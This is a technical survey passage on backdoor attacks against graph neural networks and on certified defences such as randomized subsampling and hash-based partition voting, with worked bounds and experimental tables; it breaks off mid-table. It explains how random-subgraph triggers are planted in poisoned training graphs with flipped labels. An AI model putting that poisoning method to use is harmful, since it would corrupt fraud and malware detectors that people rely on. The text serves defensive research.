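# Certified robustness and robust training of graph neural networks against backdoors

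## Backdoors in graph neural networks and what a defence can promise

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input, computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours, and then predicts a label for a node or for the whole graph. GNNs suit data about things and their connections, such as payments and the money that flows between them, user accounts and their followers, or atoms and chemical bonds. Several uses are in security, including fraud and malware detection, where attackers have a motive to make the network fail. One way to do this is with a backdoor. A backdoored network behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, a pattern that the attacker planted during training, and then it returns the label that the attacker chose.

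### How a graph neural network reaches a label

A graph consists of nodes and of edges, each of which joins two nodes. A node may also carry features, a list of numbers that describes it. The network works in rounds of message passing: in each round every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours and merges them with its own. In the notation of Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, one round is

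$$Z^{(k)} = \text{Aggregate}\left(A, Z^{(k-1)}; \theta^{(k)}\right),$$

where the matrix $A$ records which nodes are joined, $\theta^{(k)}$ stands for weights that the network learns in training, and $Z^{(0)}$ usually holds the nodes' original features.

Suppose a user $u$ of a social network has three followers, $v$, $w$ and $x$, and $v$ and $w$ also follow each other. Each node's only feature is its number of edges, so $u$ starts at 3, $v$ and $w$ at 2, and $x$ at 1. If a round adds the neighbours' values to a node's own, $u$ moves to 8, $v$ and $w$ to 7, and $x$ to 4, for a total of 26. If we first add an edge between $w$ and $x$, the same round gives 10 for $u$ and $w$ and 8 for $v$ and $x$, for a total of 36. The new edge changes the value of every node, including $v$, which it does not touch. A real graph neural network uses learned weights and longer vectors instead of plain sums,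 but changes spread through it in the same way.

In graph classification, a readout function pools the final node vectors into one vector for the graph, $z_G = \text{Readout}(Z^{(K)})$, and a classifier turns that vector into a label, such as "fake" or "genuine" for the user at the centre. The training set holds many separate graphs, each with its own label. Node classification usually involves one large graph in which some nodes are labelled and the network has to label others. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, distinguish a transductive setting, where the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph during training, from an inductive one, where new nodes join at test time. Because training and test nodes can be neighbours, an altered training node may affect the prediction for a test node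 through both the learned weights and the edges.

### The standard attack

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced the usual backdoor on graph classifiers in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*. The attacker generates a random subgraph of $t$ nodes as the trigger, joining each pair with a fixed probability. To insert this trigger in a graph, the attacker picks $t$ of the graph's nodes at random and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. The attacker does this to a small share of the training graphs and changes their labels to the target label. Because these graphs share the trigger, a network trained on them learns to associate it with the target label. At test time the attacker inserts the same trigger in a graph of their own.

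A backdoor attacker must be able to supply some training graphs, which is easy where users contribute the data, and to alter the test graph they want misclassified. They do not need to know the network's architecture. The attacker also wants to preserve accuracy on clean graphs, since a drop would show on any clean validation set.

One of the three datasets that Zhang and colleagues used has 1,481 graphs, one for each Twitter user. Each graph contains the user, the accounts they follow and their followers, about 63 nodes on average. The target label was "genuine", which an attacker would want for a fake account. By default, the trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph, or 13 nodes here, with edges between about 80% of the pairs. The attacker altered 5% of the training graphs (the poisoning rate), or about 49 of 987. Accuracy on clean test graphs fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

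The experiment that matters most for the theory of defences separated the trigger's effect in training from its effect at test time. Zhang and colleagues inserted the trigger in the training graphs only, the test graphs only, both, or neither, and each time counted how many test graphs from other classes received the target label. They did the same for a set of Bitcoin transactions, labelled licit or illicit, and for COLLAB, a set of scientists' collaboration networks from three fields of physics.

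| Trigger inserted in | Twitter | Bitcoin | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| training graphs only | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| test graphs only | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| both | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The top row is not zero because a cleanly trained network makes mistakes too. On Twitter, the trigger adds 0.09 when it is only in the training graphs, 0.05 when it is only in the test graphs, and 0.63 when it is in both, so most of the damage requires both. On COLLAB, by contrast, a trigger in the test graph alone raises the figure for a cleanly trained network from 0.25 to 0.52. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a general loss of accuracy: the network makes more errors, and these lean towards the target label because that class has the most training graphs.

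Other attacks are more flexible. Xi and colleagues fit the trigger to each graph, and they alter the weights of a pre-trained network that others may download instead of poisoning training data. Their triggered graphs reached the target class more than 91.4% of the time, and the attack reduced accuracy by less than 1.4%. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a model that several parties train together without pooling their graphs. The attack learns both the location and the shape of triggers of three to five nodes. Even the simple attack does not depend on one fixed pattern. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger for every graph, the success rate on Twitter was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a fixed trigger. They also searched for suspiciously dense subgraphs, but found the trigger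 in only 5% of the Twitter graphs, even though the search was given the trigger size. A defender who wants certainty therefore has to cover every trigger up to some size, whatever its shape.

### Three equations

A certificate is a proof, computed for one prediction, that no change within a stated budget can alter that prediction. Let $D$ be the clean training data and $D'$ the same data after an attacker has altered a limited part of it. The same training procedure produces the classifier $f_D$ from $D$ and $f_{D'}$ from $D'$. Let $G$ be a clean test graph and $G'$ the same graph with a trigger. The rows of the table, from top to bottom, concern $f_D(G)$, $f_{D'}(G)$, $f_D(G')$ and $f_{D'}(G')$. A proof can equate these predictions in three ways.

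**Test-input certificate.** The model stays fixed and the test graph varies. For a clean-trained and for a poisoned model respectively, the statement is

$$f_D(G') = f_D(G), \qquad f_{D'}(G') = f_{D'}(G) \qquad \text{for every } G' \text{ within the budget.}$$

The equation for the poisoned model rules out the increase from 0.28 to 0.82 for the predictions it covers. It does not rule out the increase from 0.19 to 0.28, which is the poison's effect on predictions for clean graphs. A test-input certificate also applies to a downloaded network with tampered weights, because the proof does not depend on where the model came from.

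**Training certificate.** Here the test graph stays fixed and the training data vary:

$$f_{D'}(G') = f_D(G'), \qquad f_{D'}(G) = f_D(G) \qquad \text{for every } D' \text{ within the budget.}$$

The equation with $G'$ applies to backdoors and the one with $G$ to plain data poisoning, where the test input is clean. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) draws the same distinction. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020), an early certified defence for image and tabular data, aims at the backdoor form, in which a test input with the trigger should get the same label whether or not the training data contained the backdoor patterns. This guarantee rules out the rise in attack success rate from 0.24 to 0.82 on Twitter, but it does not limit the trigger's effect on a clean model. That effect is large on COLLAB, where the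 attacker would still have a success rate of 0.52 even if every prediction had a training certificate. The guarantee also does not cover tampering with the weights after training.

**Joint certificate.** Both vary:

$$f_{D'}(G') = f_D(G) \qquad \text{for every } D' \text{ and } G' \text{ within their budgets.}$$

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give the most explicit version, though they test it only on images. They treat the training set and the test input as one object and give the attacker four separate budgets: the number of training examples that can be changed ($m_p$), and the distances that each example's features ($\varepsilon_f$), its label ($\varepsilon_l$) and the test input ($\varepsilon_{te}$) can move. With $\varepsilon_{te} = 0$ this becomes a training certificate, and with $m_p = 0$ a test-input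 certificate. It does not cover attacks that exceed the budgets or the errors that the clean model makes on clean graphs (the 0.19 in the top row).

Joint certificates, which cover changes to training and test data together, are scarce. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) offers one for changes to a limited number of features, but not for graphs. Gosch and colleagues sorted sixteen certificates against poisoning and backdoors by what they cover. They counted four for backdoors, of which only their own applied to node classification, and it assumes that the attacker changes node features but not edges. The four include the defence of Weber and colleagues, but its stated goal has the same triggered input on both sides of the equation, so it amounts to a training certificate rather than a joint one.

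### When two certificates make a joint one

A test-input certificate and a training certificate add up to a joint certificate when they meet in a common term. This can happen along two routes:

$$f_{D'}(G') = f_D(G') = f_D(G) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f_{D'}(G') = f_{D'}(G) = f_D(G).$$

The left-hand route needs a training certificate for the triggered graph and a test-input certificate for the clean-trained model. The right-hand route needs a test-input certificate for the poisoned model and a training certificate for the clean graph. Any other pairing fails. For example, $f_{D'}(G) = f_D(G)$ and $f_D(G') = f_D(G)$ both hold for a perfect backdoor, which is designed to have no effect on clean graphs or in a clean model, and neither equation involves $f_{D'}(G')$. The two proofs must also concern the same classifier. A proof about a vote over pieces of the test graph cannot be combined with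 one about a vote among separately trained models until somebody builds a classifier that uses both votes and proves both guarantees for it.

In practice, a defender with poisoned data cannot train and examine $f_D$, so work that takes the left-hand route tends to rely on an assumption about it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends training certificates to backdoors, provided that the trigger fails against a model trained on clean data. The Twitter figures (0.24 against 0.19) are roughly consistent with this condition, but the COLLAB figures (0.52 against 0.25) are not. The right-hand route needs only the poisoned model and a clean copy of the test graph. A researcher with a held-out test set has such copies, but an operator who receives a graph from a stranger does not, since that graph may already be $G'$.

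### Unchanged is not the same as correct

A test-input certificate for a backdoored model guarantees that the predicted label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. One cause of wrong labels is ordinary error. On Twitter, the poisoned model classifies 28% of the fake accounts as genuine even without a trigger, and a certificate for one of these predictions would guarantee only that the account keeps its wrong label.

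The trigger may instead already be in the graph when it arrives. If the trigger has 13 nodes and the certificate covers changes among at least 13 nodes, then it also covers removing the trigger. The clean graph must therefore get the same label, so the trigger has not changed it. But if the certificate covers only three nodes, the graphs within its budget still contain most of the trigger, and the certified label may well be the attacker's.

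Yang and colleagues handle the two situations with separate theorems. For a clean graph that their defence classifies correctly, they compute how large a trigger can be before the label could change. For a graph that already contains the trigger, they take a vote over its parts. If the target label still wins, they call it a "certified backdoored graph", meaning that it provably evades the defence. In their experiments, none of the graphs from their own attack met this condition, but that doesn't prove the same for all triggers.

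### Measures

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, and it is hard to interpret unless we know whether the training data were clean or poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class. Names for these measures vary between authors. Zhang and colleagues use "backdoor accuracy" for the poisoned model's accuracy on clean graphs, while Yang and colleagues use it for the attack success rate, so a high value is good in one paper and bad in the other.

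Certified accuracy brings correctness back in. If $R(G_i)$ is the largest budget for which the prediction on test graph $G_i$ provably stays the same, and $y_i$ is the true label, then certified accuracy at budget $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(G_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ R(G_i) \ge b\right],$$

the share of test graphs that are both right and proven stable. No attack within the budget can push accuracy below this figure. An attack success rate carries no such assurance, because it belongs to the attack that produced it and a better attack may raise it.

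Papers measure the attacker's budget in different units. Trigger size is the number of nodes in the trigger, and the certified trigger size of a prediction is the largest number of trigger nodes for which the prediction provably holds. A trigger of $t$ nodes can alter up to $t(t-1)/2$ node pairs, which is 78 pairs for 13 nodes. Yang and colleagues instead add the number of nodes whose features change to the number of edges that change. By that count, a five-node trigger can make up to 15 changes and a six-node trigger up to 21, so their "size 20" covers every trigger of five nodes, although the phrase suggests twenty.

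Many certificates are based on a vote among base classifiers. Each base classifier is either one of several models or one model run on one altered copy of the input. The vote margin is the winning class's lead over the runner-up. If an attacker can change at most $k$ votes within their budget, the winner is safe whenever the margin exceeds $2k$, because moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the margin by two. Some defences count all the votes, which gives a deterministic certificate. Others estimate the vote from random samples, so their certificates hold with a chosen confidence, which is 0.999 in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

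### Three positions

Defenders have taken three approaches. The first is to protect the prediction on the test graph, assuming that the model may be backdoored. These defences run the model on random samples or fixed parts of the graph and take a vote over its predictions, so that a small trigger affects too few votes to change the result.

Other defences prove that a bounded number of poisoned graphs or nodes in the training data cannot change a given prediction. This work is newer for graphs. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that most existing certified defences dealt with test-time attacks, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, still describe certified robustness to poisoning as "largely underexplored".

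The remaining defences offer no proof. During training, they isolate suspicious samples and weaken what the network has learned from them. The argument for this approach over test-time certificates is that certificates leave the backdoor in the model. *BadGCL* (2026), an attack on networks that learn tasks in sequence, makes this point about a certified defence that votes at inference, arguing that the vote can disturb predictions but cannot erase the learned association. That is true, but the association does not harm a prediction as long as the trigger stays within the size certified for that prediction.

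## Certifying the test graph by random subsampling

Randomized subsampling runs the network on many random fragments of the test graph and returns the most common label. It can protect a prediction even if the defender doesn't know whether the network has a backdoor, how it got there or what the trigger looks like. The proof uses nothing about the network except its labels for these fragments, so it holds for any architecture. Zhang and colleagues proposed this defence in the same paper as their attack. They wanted a proof because attackers in image classification had often broken defences that lacked one.

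The method comes from image classification too. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, delete all but a few random pixels from each copy of an image, classify the copies with the network, and prove how many pixels can change in the original image without changing the majority vote. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median certificate covered 8 changed pixels, compared with 4 for a concurrent method that adds random noise to the pixels. On ImageNet, a set of photographs, it covered 16, compared with 1 for the noise method.

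### From one graph to a hundred votes

A graph $G$ with $|G|$ nodes has $s = |G|(|G|-1)/2$ pairs of nodes. The defence writes the graph as a vector with one entry per pair, which is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 if not. It then takes four steps.

1. Draw a random share $\beta$ of the entries, $z = \lceil \beta s \rceil$ in number. Keep their values, set all other entries to 0, and turn the vector back into a graph. This copy has all the original nodes but only the edges that the draw happened to keep.
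2. Repeat the draw until there are $d$ copies. Zhang and colleagues use $\beta = 10\%$ and $d = 100$ by default.
3. Let the network, which serves as the base classifier, label every copy. The label $l$ with the most votes, $d_l$ of them, is the prediction.
4. Use $d_l$ to bound the share of votes that $l$ would receive if every possible copy voted, and work out the largest trigger that cannot overturn this result.

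Some node features depend on the edges. In all three datasets used by Zhang and colleagues, a node's only feature is its degree, the number of edges it has. The defender has to recompute the degrees from each copy. Otherwise, a trigger edge dropped from a copy would still be counted in the degrees of its two nodes, and the trigger would influence every vote.

Unlike the image version, the graph version also has no separate code for deleted data. Levine and Feizi give a deleted pixel a special code that differs from every colour, so the network can distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. Zhang and colleagues set a deleted pair of nodes to 0, which is also the code for a pair without an edge. This does not affect the proof, but the network cannot distinguish a deleted pair from an unconnected one.

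The fourth step is necessary because 100 copies are a tiny sample of all the possible ones. Let $p_l$ be the share of all possible copies that the network would label $l$. Zhang and colleagues bound it from below with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way of estimating a proportion from a count:

$$\underline{p_l} = B(\alpha;\, d_l,\, d - d_l + 1),$$

where $B$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a Beta distribution with the two parameters shown. In words, $\underline{p_l}$ is the true share at which $d_l$ or more votes out of $d$ would occur with probability $\alpha$. Any smaller share would make the observed count even less likely. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound holds with confidence 0.999. For a unanimous vote it is simply the solution of $p^d = \alpha$.

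Levine and Feizi point out that the certificate applies to the ideal classifier that counts every possible copy, and a prediction based on 100 random copies may occasionally differ from that classifier's. They use one sample to choose the label and another to compute the bound, and let the classifier abstain when the vote is too close. Zhang and colleagues describe using a single sample for both. With two classes, this can raise the chance of a false certificate from 0.001 to at most 0.002, because either class might win a majority by chance. Defences that vote over fixed parts of the graph, such as Yang and colleagues' (30 parts by default), avoid sampling error.

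A network trained only on whole graphs may mislabel copies that have 90% of their pairs blanked out. Zhang and colleagues therefore train as usual, except that they replace each graph in every training batch with a new random copy, made at the same $\beta$, before updating the weights.

### How far a trigger can move the vote

Suppose that a trigger changes at most $R$ pairs of $G$ and so turns it into $G'$. Imagine making the copies of $G$ and $G'$ with the same random draws. If a draw contains none of the changed pairs, the two copies are identical and the network gives them the same label. There are $\binom{s}{z}$ possible draws, and $\binom{s-R}{z}$ of them avoid all $R$ changed pairs. The share of draws that include at least one changed pair is therefore at most

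$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{s-R}{z}}{\binom{s}{z}}.$$

In the worst case, every one of these draws voted for $l$ before and votes for the attacker's label now, so $l$ keeps at least $p_l - \Delta$ of the votes. It certainly still wins if this is more than half. Replacing $p_l$ with its lower bound gives $\underline{p_l} - \Delta > 0.5$, or

$$\frac{\binom{s-R}{z}}{\binom{s}{z}} > 1.5 - \underline{p_l}.$$

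The largest $R$ that satisfies this inequality is the number of changed pairs that the prediction can provably withstand.

A label needs half the votes to win when there are two classes but can win with fewer when there are three, as in COLLAB, so the inequality is stricter than necessary there. Levine and Feizi also prove a version that compares the winner with the runner-up and requires a lead of more than $2\Delta$. Its bounds must hold for all classes at the same time, which makes each bound looser.

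An attacker chooses a number of nodes, however, and not a number of pairs. Since $T$ nodes have $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, Zhang and colleagues substitute this number for $R$, and the certified trigger size is the largest $T$ for which

$$\frac{\binom{s - T(T-1)/2}{z}}{\binom{s}{z}} > 1.5 - \underline{p_l}.$$

This covers every trigger on up to $T$ existing nodes, whatever its shape and location, but not triggers that also alter node features unrelated to the edges, since the vector doesn't include those features.

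### An example with 63 nodes

The numbers below come from applying Zhang and colleagues' inequality to a graph of 63 nodes, the average size in the Twitter dataset. Their paper does not work through a numerical example.

Such a graph has $s = 63 \times 62 / 2 = 1{,}953$ pairs, and at $\beta = 10\%$ each copy keeps $z = 196$ of them. If all 100 copies receive the same label, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.933$, so the right-hand side is about 0.567. The left-hand side shrinks as the number of changed pairs grows:

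| Changed pairs $R$ | Share of draws that avoid them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.728 |
| 5 | 0.589 |
| 6 | 0.530 |
| 7 | 0.476 |

The prediction withstands $R = 5$ changed pairs but not 6. Three nodes form 3 pairs and four nodes form 6, so the certified trigger size is $T = 3$.

With 100 copies, the defender can certify at most three nodes, and the winner needs at least 90 votes to do so. Certifying two nodes, which amounts to a single added or deleted edge, takes 76 votes. More copies improve the estimate, but they can add only a fourth node, which takes about 230 unanimous votes. Even if the defender knew that $p_l = 1$, the right-hand side would be 0.5, which allows $R = 6$ and $T = 4$, while the default trigger on Twitter has 13 nodes.

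### A ceiling for graphs of any size

The defender might hope for more on larger graphs, where a trigger of a given size affects a smaller part of the whole. The inequality rules this out. Written as a product, its left-hand side is

$$\frac{\binom{s-R}{z}}{\binom{s}{z}} = \prod_{i=0}^{R-1}\left(1 - \frac{z}{s-i}\right) \le (1-\beta)^R \le e^{-\beta R}.$$

Since $\underline{p_l}$ cannot exceed 1, the left-hand side has to be greater than 0.5. It follows that

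$$R < \frac{\ln 2}{\beta} \approx \frac{0.69}{\beta}.$$

The bound does not depend on the size of the graph, because a copy with 10% of the pairs has about a 10% chance of including any given changed pair in a graph of any size. With seven changed pairs, more than half of the copies include at least one of them, and the proof treats all those copies as lost.

The step from pairs to nodes makes the limit tighter, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. To double the certified trigger size, the defender has to keep only about a quarter as many pairs. For the 63-node graph, the four values of $\beta$ that Zhang and colleagues tested give these limits:

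| Share kept $\beta$ | Pairs per copy | Certified trigger size, 100 unanimous votes | Highest possible, $p_l = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 5 nodes | 5 nodes |
| 10% | 196 | 3 nodes | 4 nodes |
| 20% | 391 | 2 nodes | 3 nodes |
| 30% | 586 | 2 nodes | 2 nodes |

A certificate for the 13-node trigger would have to cover 78 changed pairs. Even with $p_l = 1$, each copy could then keep at most 16 of the 1,953 pairs, or 0.8%. About half the pairs in the Twitter graphs have an edge, so the network would have to identify a fake account from roughly eight edges among 63 nodes. No one has reported accuracy for copies this sparse on Twitter. The closest comparison is on MNIST, where Levine and Feizi's classifier reaches about 97% accuracy given 45 of an image's 784 pixels, but only about 32% given five, or 0.6%.

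At $\beta = 10\%$, a tighter proof could not raise this ceiling if it had to hold for every network. A backdoored network could return the target label whenever its input contains any of seven particular edges, none of which is in the clean graph, and the correct label otherwise. All copies of the clean graph then receive the correct label, so the vote is unanimous. Once the attacker adds the seven edges, which fit among five nodes, 52% of the copies contain at least one of them and the target label wins.

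*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) reaches a similar limit for a related defence, which adds random noise to the graph's structure instead of deleting most of it. The defence's guarantee is provably the best possible when nothing is known about the network. The paper suggests improving the guarantee by using information about the particular network, but this would give up some of the generality that makes the approach attractive for a suspect model.

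*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) randomizes the copies differently, taking into account that most graphs are sparse, with far fewer edges than pairs of nodes. In tests on node classification, it reports stronger certificates than Levine and Feizi's method, with a wider gap for changes to edges than for changes to node attributes. It still concludes that none of the graph models it tested are really robust, especially to changes in structure. Its advantage over Levine and Feizi's method may be smaller on data such as the Twitter graphs, which are not sparse.

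### Results on three datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on the Bitcoin, Twitter and COLLAB datasets with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common type of graph neural network. The clearest figures are for Twitter with the 13-node trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. The first row gives results for the undefended network, and the other two give results for the vote over subsampled copies.

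| Defence | Clean accuracy, clean training data | Clean accuracy, poisoned training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Vote only, network trained on whole graphs | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Vote, network trained on subsampled graphs | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

With suitable training, subsampling removes most of the trigger's effect without visibly reducing accuracy. The remaining 0.35 is not far above the undefended poisoned network's 0.28 on clean fake accounts.

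For the same setting, the paper's text instead reports that attack success falls by 0.39 and accuracy by 0.02. A fall of 0.39 from 0.82 would leave attack success at 0.43, but the table lists 0.35, a fall of 0.47. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, which might come from separate training runs. This report uses 0.35 because the table also lists the accuracies from the same comparison.

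The middle row qualifies the claim that the defence works on any model. The certificate is valid for a network trained on whole graphs, but that network is right less than half the time on a test set with two classes of almost equal size. Someone who downloads a suspect network would probably have to train it further on labelled, subsampled graphs before the vote became useful.

#### The two settings

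A larger $\beta$ raises both accuracy and attack success, since each copy retains more of the graph and more of the trigger. Across the three datasets, the defended network is generally less vulnerable to the trigger than the undefended one, but somewhat less accurate on clean graphs.

The number of copies hardly matters for either measure once it exceeds 10. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 10 to 1,000 and suggest that a few dozen votes are enough because the datasets have only two or three classes. But ten unanimous votes give a lower bound of only 0.501, which is too low to certify even one changed pair on the 63-node graph. A defender who doesn't need a certificate can therefore use far fewer copies.

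#### The size of the trigger

The benefit nearly disappears as the trigger grows. When the trigger has 19 nodes, 30% of the number in the average Twitter graph, the undefended attack succeeds about 90% of the time, and subsampling lowers this by less than one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to small certified trigger sizes. In their default setup, every Twitter test graph had a certified trigger size below 10% of the average graph size, or at most six nodes. The inequality gives a stricter limit of three nodes for graphs of any size when $\beta = 10\%$ and there are 100 copies. Certified accuracy for triggers of four or more nodes is therefore zero at these settings, however well the network performs.

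But small certificates cannot explain why the defence works at 13 nodes and fails at 19, because both triggers are far larger than it can certify. The smallest trigger tested on Twitter and COLLAB was 5% of the average graph, or four nodes on both. At the default settings, the proof covers none of the reductions in attack success measured on these two datasets.

A more likely explanation is how much of the trigger remains in each copy. The trigger joins about 80% of its pairs, while edges already join about 52% of the pairs in an average Twitter graph, so inserting 13 trigger nodes changes about 38 of their 78 pairs. At $\beta = 10\%$, only about 2% of the copies contain none of the changed pairs, so the proof counts almost all the votes as lost. But the average copy contains only about four changed pairs, and the measured success rate suggests that this is often too few for the network to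 recognise the trigger. With 19 trigger nodes, the average rises to about eight. These estimates fit the results, but no experiment has tested the explanation directly.

Training on subsampled graphs may also contribute. Subsampling breaks up the trigger in the poisoned training graphs, as it does in the test graph, so the network may learn a weaker backdoor. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of the vote. The certificate ignores any benefit from training because it rests on worst-case assumptions about the trained network. Defences that randomize the training data to prove something about training are a different method with a different guarantee.

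Bitcoin is the exception, because the proof can cover the default attack there. Its graphs have only about 12 nodes on average, so the default trigger, again 20% of the average graph, has three. On a 12-node graph with $\beta = 10\%$, the inequality certifies three nodes if at least 92 of the 100 copies agree. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many Bitcoin graphs reach that level of agreement. Whether the proof can cover an attack depends on the absolute number of trigger nodes, which can be hard to see when trigger size is given as a percentage of the average graph.

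### Later attacks

Xi and colleagues tested a variant of subsampling against their own Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA). Their variant deletes whole nodes instead of pairs, and sets some features of the remaining nodes to zero. They used a network pre-trained on one set of molecules and adapted to predict whether chemicals are toxic. Keeping less of each graph reduced both the attack's success and the accuracy on clean graphs, and they concluded that the defence "may not be a viable option".

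They used subsampling to check incoming graphs and did not describe retraining the network for it. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore have the same cause as the poor middle row in the Twitter results.

Deleting whole nodes could, in principle, allow a certificate to cover changes to node features as well as edges. Xi and colleagues do not derive such a certificate. By the same counting argument, certifying a 63-node graph against a four-node trigger would require each copy to keep at most nine nodes, even with $p_l = 1$. Those nine nodes have only 36 pairs among them, whereas deleting pairs leaves 196 for the same trigger size.

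A later attack added or deleted up to five edges wherever this misled the network most, rather than inserting a fixed subgraph. Subsampling reduced the attack's success sharply on one of four datasets and only modestly on the other three. It also lowered the accuracy of the network trained on clean data by 16 percentage points on one dataset and 31 on another. The certificate can cover five changed edges on a graph of average size in the Twitter dataset, but this test used ten subsampled copies of each graph, too few to certify anything at the confidence level Zhang and colleagues chose.

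Randomized smoothing, the family of defences that includes subsampling, is still a standard test for attacks. *BadImplant* (2026), for example, evaluates its attack against smoothing on five datasets. The triggers in such tests are usually larger than any certificate covers, so a successful attack does not contradict the proof.

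## Certifying the test graph by dividing it into fixed parts

A defender can divide the test graph into parts that share no edges, have the network label each part, and take a vote. Each changed edge lies in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The division is the same every time, so the certificate holds with certainty, without the sampling error that comes from drawing random copies.

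### Why a few changed parts cannot overturn a large margin

The division uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any string of characters into a number without a visible pattern. The usual choice is MD5, which returns a whole number from 0 to $2^{128}-1$. To place the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ in one of $T$ parts, the defender writes the two node numbers one after the other, smaller number first, hashes the result, and keeps the remainder after dividing by $T$:

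$$i_{uv} = \left(h[\text{str}(u) + \text{str}(v)] \bmod T\right) + 1.$$

Each part keeps all the nodes but only the edges that this rule assigns to it. As with subsampling, the defender must recompute any degrees within each part.

The rule depends only on the node numbers, so when an attacker adds or deletes an edge, every other edge stays in its part. A defender who grouped edges by how densely the nodes connect would lose this property, since one new edge could rearrange all the parts. The attacker must also be unable to renumber the nodes.

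Suppose that $T_y$ parts vote for the winning label $y$ and $T_z$ for the runner-up $z$, and that an attack changes at most $m$ parts. In the worst case, each changed part moves a vote from $y$ to $z$, so afterwards

$$T'_y \ge T_y - m, \qquad T'_z \le T_z + m.$$

When two labels tie, the one with the smaller number wins. Label $y$ therefore needs more votes than $z$ if $z$ has the smaller number, but only as many votes if $y$ does. Both cases are covered by

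$$T_y - m > T_z + m - \mathbb{1}[y<z],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y<z]$ is 1 if $y$ has the smaller number and 0 otherwise. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m \le m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}[y<z] - 1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

For example, with 20 votes against 10, the prediction withstands five changed parts if $y$ wins ties and four if it does not. No proof can guarantee a larger number without knowing more about the network, because a network could give label $z$ to each of $m^*+1$ changed parts.

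A unanimous vote among $T$ parts certifies about $T/2$ changed edges, so the bound grows with the number of parts, whereas extra copies in subsampling only sharpen the estimate. But each part holds only about $1/T$ of the edges, so adding parts leaves fewer edges in each. With ten parts, each holds about as many edges as a random copy that keeps 10% of the node pairs. Ten unanimous votes certify four or five changed edges, and a hundred unanimous random copies certified five on the 63-node graph. For the same amount of graph per vote, fixed parts give certainty and need far fewer runs of the network, but they do not certify against larger triggers.

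### GNNCert: separate divisions for edges and features

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was the first to use a hash function in this way for graph classification. It divides the edges and also the node features, which the subsampling certificate doesn't cover. When it divides the features, every part has all the edges, but only the nodes assigned to that part keep their features, and the other nodes' features are set to zero. An attacker who rewrites all the features of one node therefore changes only one part.

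To cover both kinds of change, Xia and colleagues combine $T_s$ groups of edges with $T_f$ groups of features, which makes $T_s \times T_f$ parts. Each edge now appears in $T_f$ parts and each node's features in $T_s$. An attack on $a$ edges and the features of $b$ nodes is therefore safe if

$$a\,T_f + b\,T_s \le m^*.$$

With 30 groups of each, the network has to label 900 parts. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 15 changes in total, the same number that 30 parts can certify for edges alone.

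The formula printed in *GNNCert* omits the final $-1$ from the bound above, which makes some certificates one change too large. Suppose $y$ has 16 votes, $z$ has 14, and $z$ wins ties. The printed formula allows one changed part, but moving one vote produces a 15–15 tie, which $z$ wins. The condition Xia and colleagues state just before the formula gives the correct answer.

The GNNCert paper reports tests on eight datasets, with two-thirds of the graphs in each used for training and parts of those graphs added to the training data. According to the paper, adding these parts considerably improves the certificates, and GNNCert outperforms three randomized defences, including subsampling. The subsampling defence in that comparison used 1,000 copies that each kept 10% of the graph. When each copy keeps 10%, subsampling cannot certify more than six changed pairs, however many copies it uses,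 so GNNCert's advantage may come partly from this setting.

The networks in these experiments were trained on clean data. The theorem holds for any network, including a backdoored one, but the experiments did not measure the vote margins of a backdoored network.

### A vote by a backdoored federated model

Yang and colleagues tested such a network. Their defence assigns each edge and each node's features to one of the same $T$ parts, which avoids multiplying the number of parts. The prediction is safe as long as no more than $m^*$ edges and nodes in total are changed. But each vote rests on little information, because a part has about $1/T$ of the edges and most of these join nodes whose features are zero.

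Several clients trained the model through federated learning. By default, a fifth of them were malicious and put triggers in half of their training graphs, so about 10% of all training graphs were poisoned. Besides BITCOIN and COLLAB, the datasets cover molecules (MUTAG), protein structures (PROTEINS and DD) and online discussions (RDT-M5K).

| Dataset | Edges per graph | Edges per part, 30 parts | Clean accuracy, clean training, no defence | Attack success rate, no defence | Accuracy of the vote on triggered graphs |
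|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 14.2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
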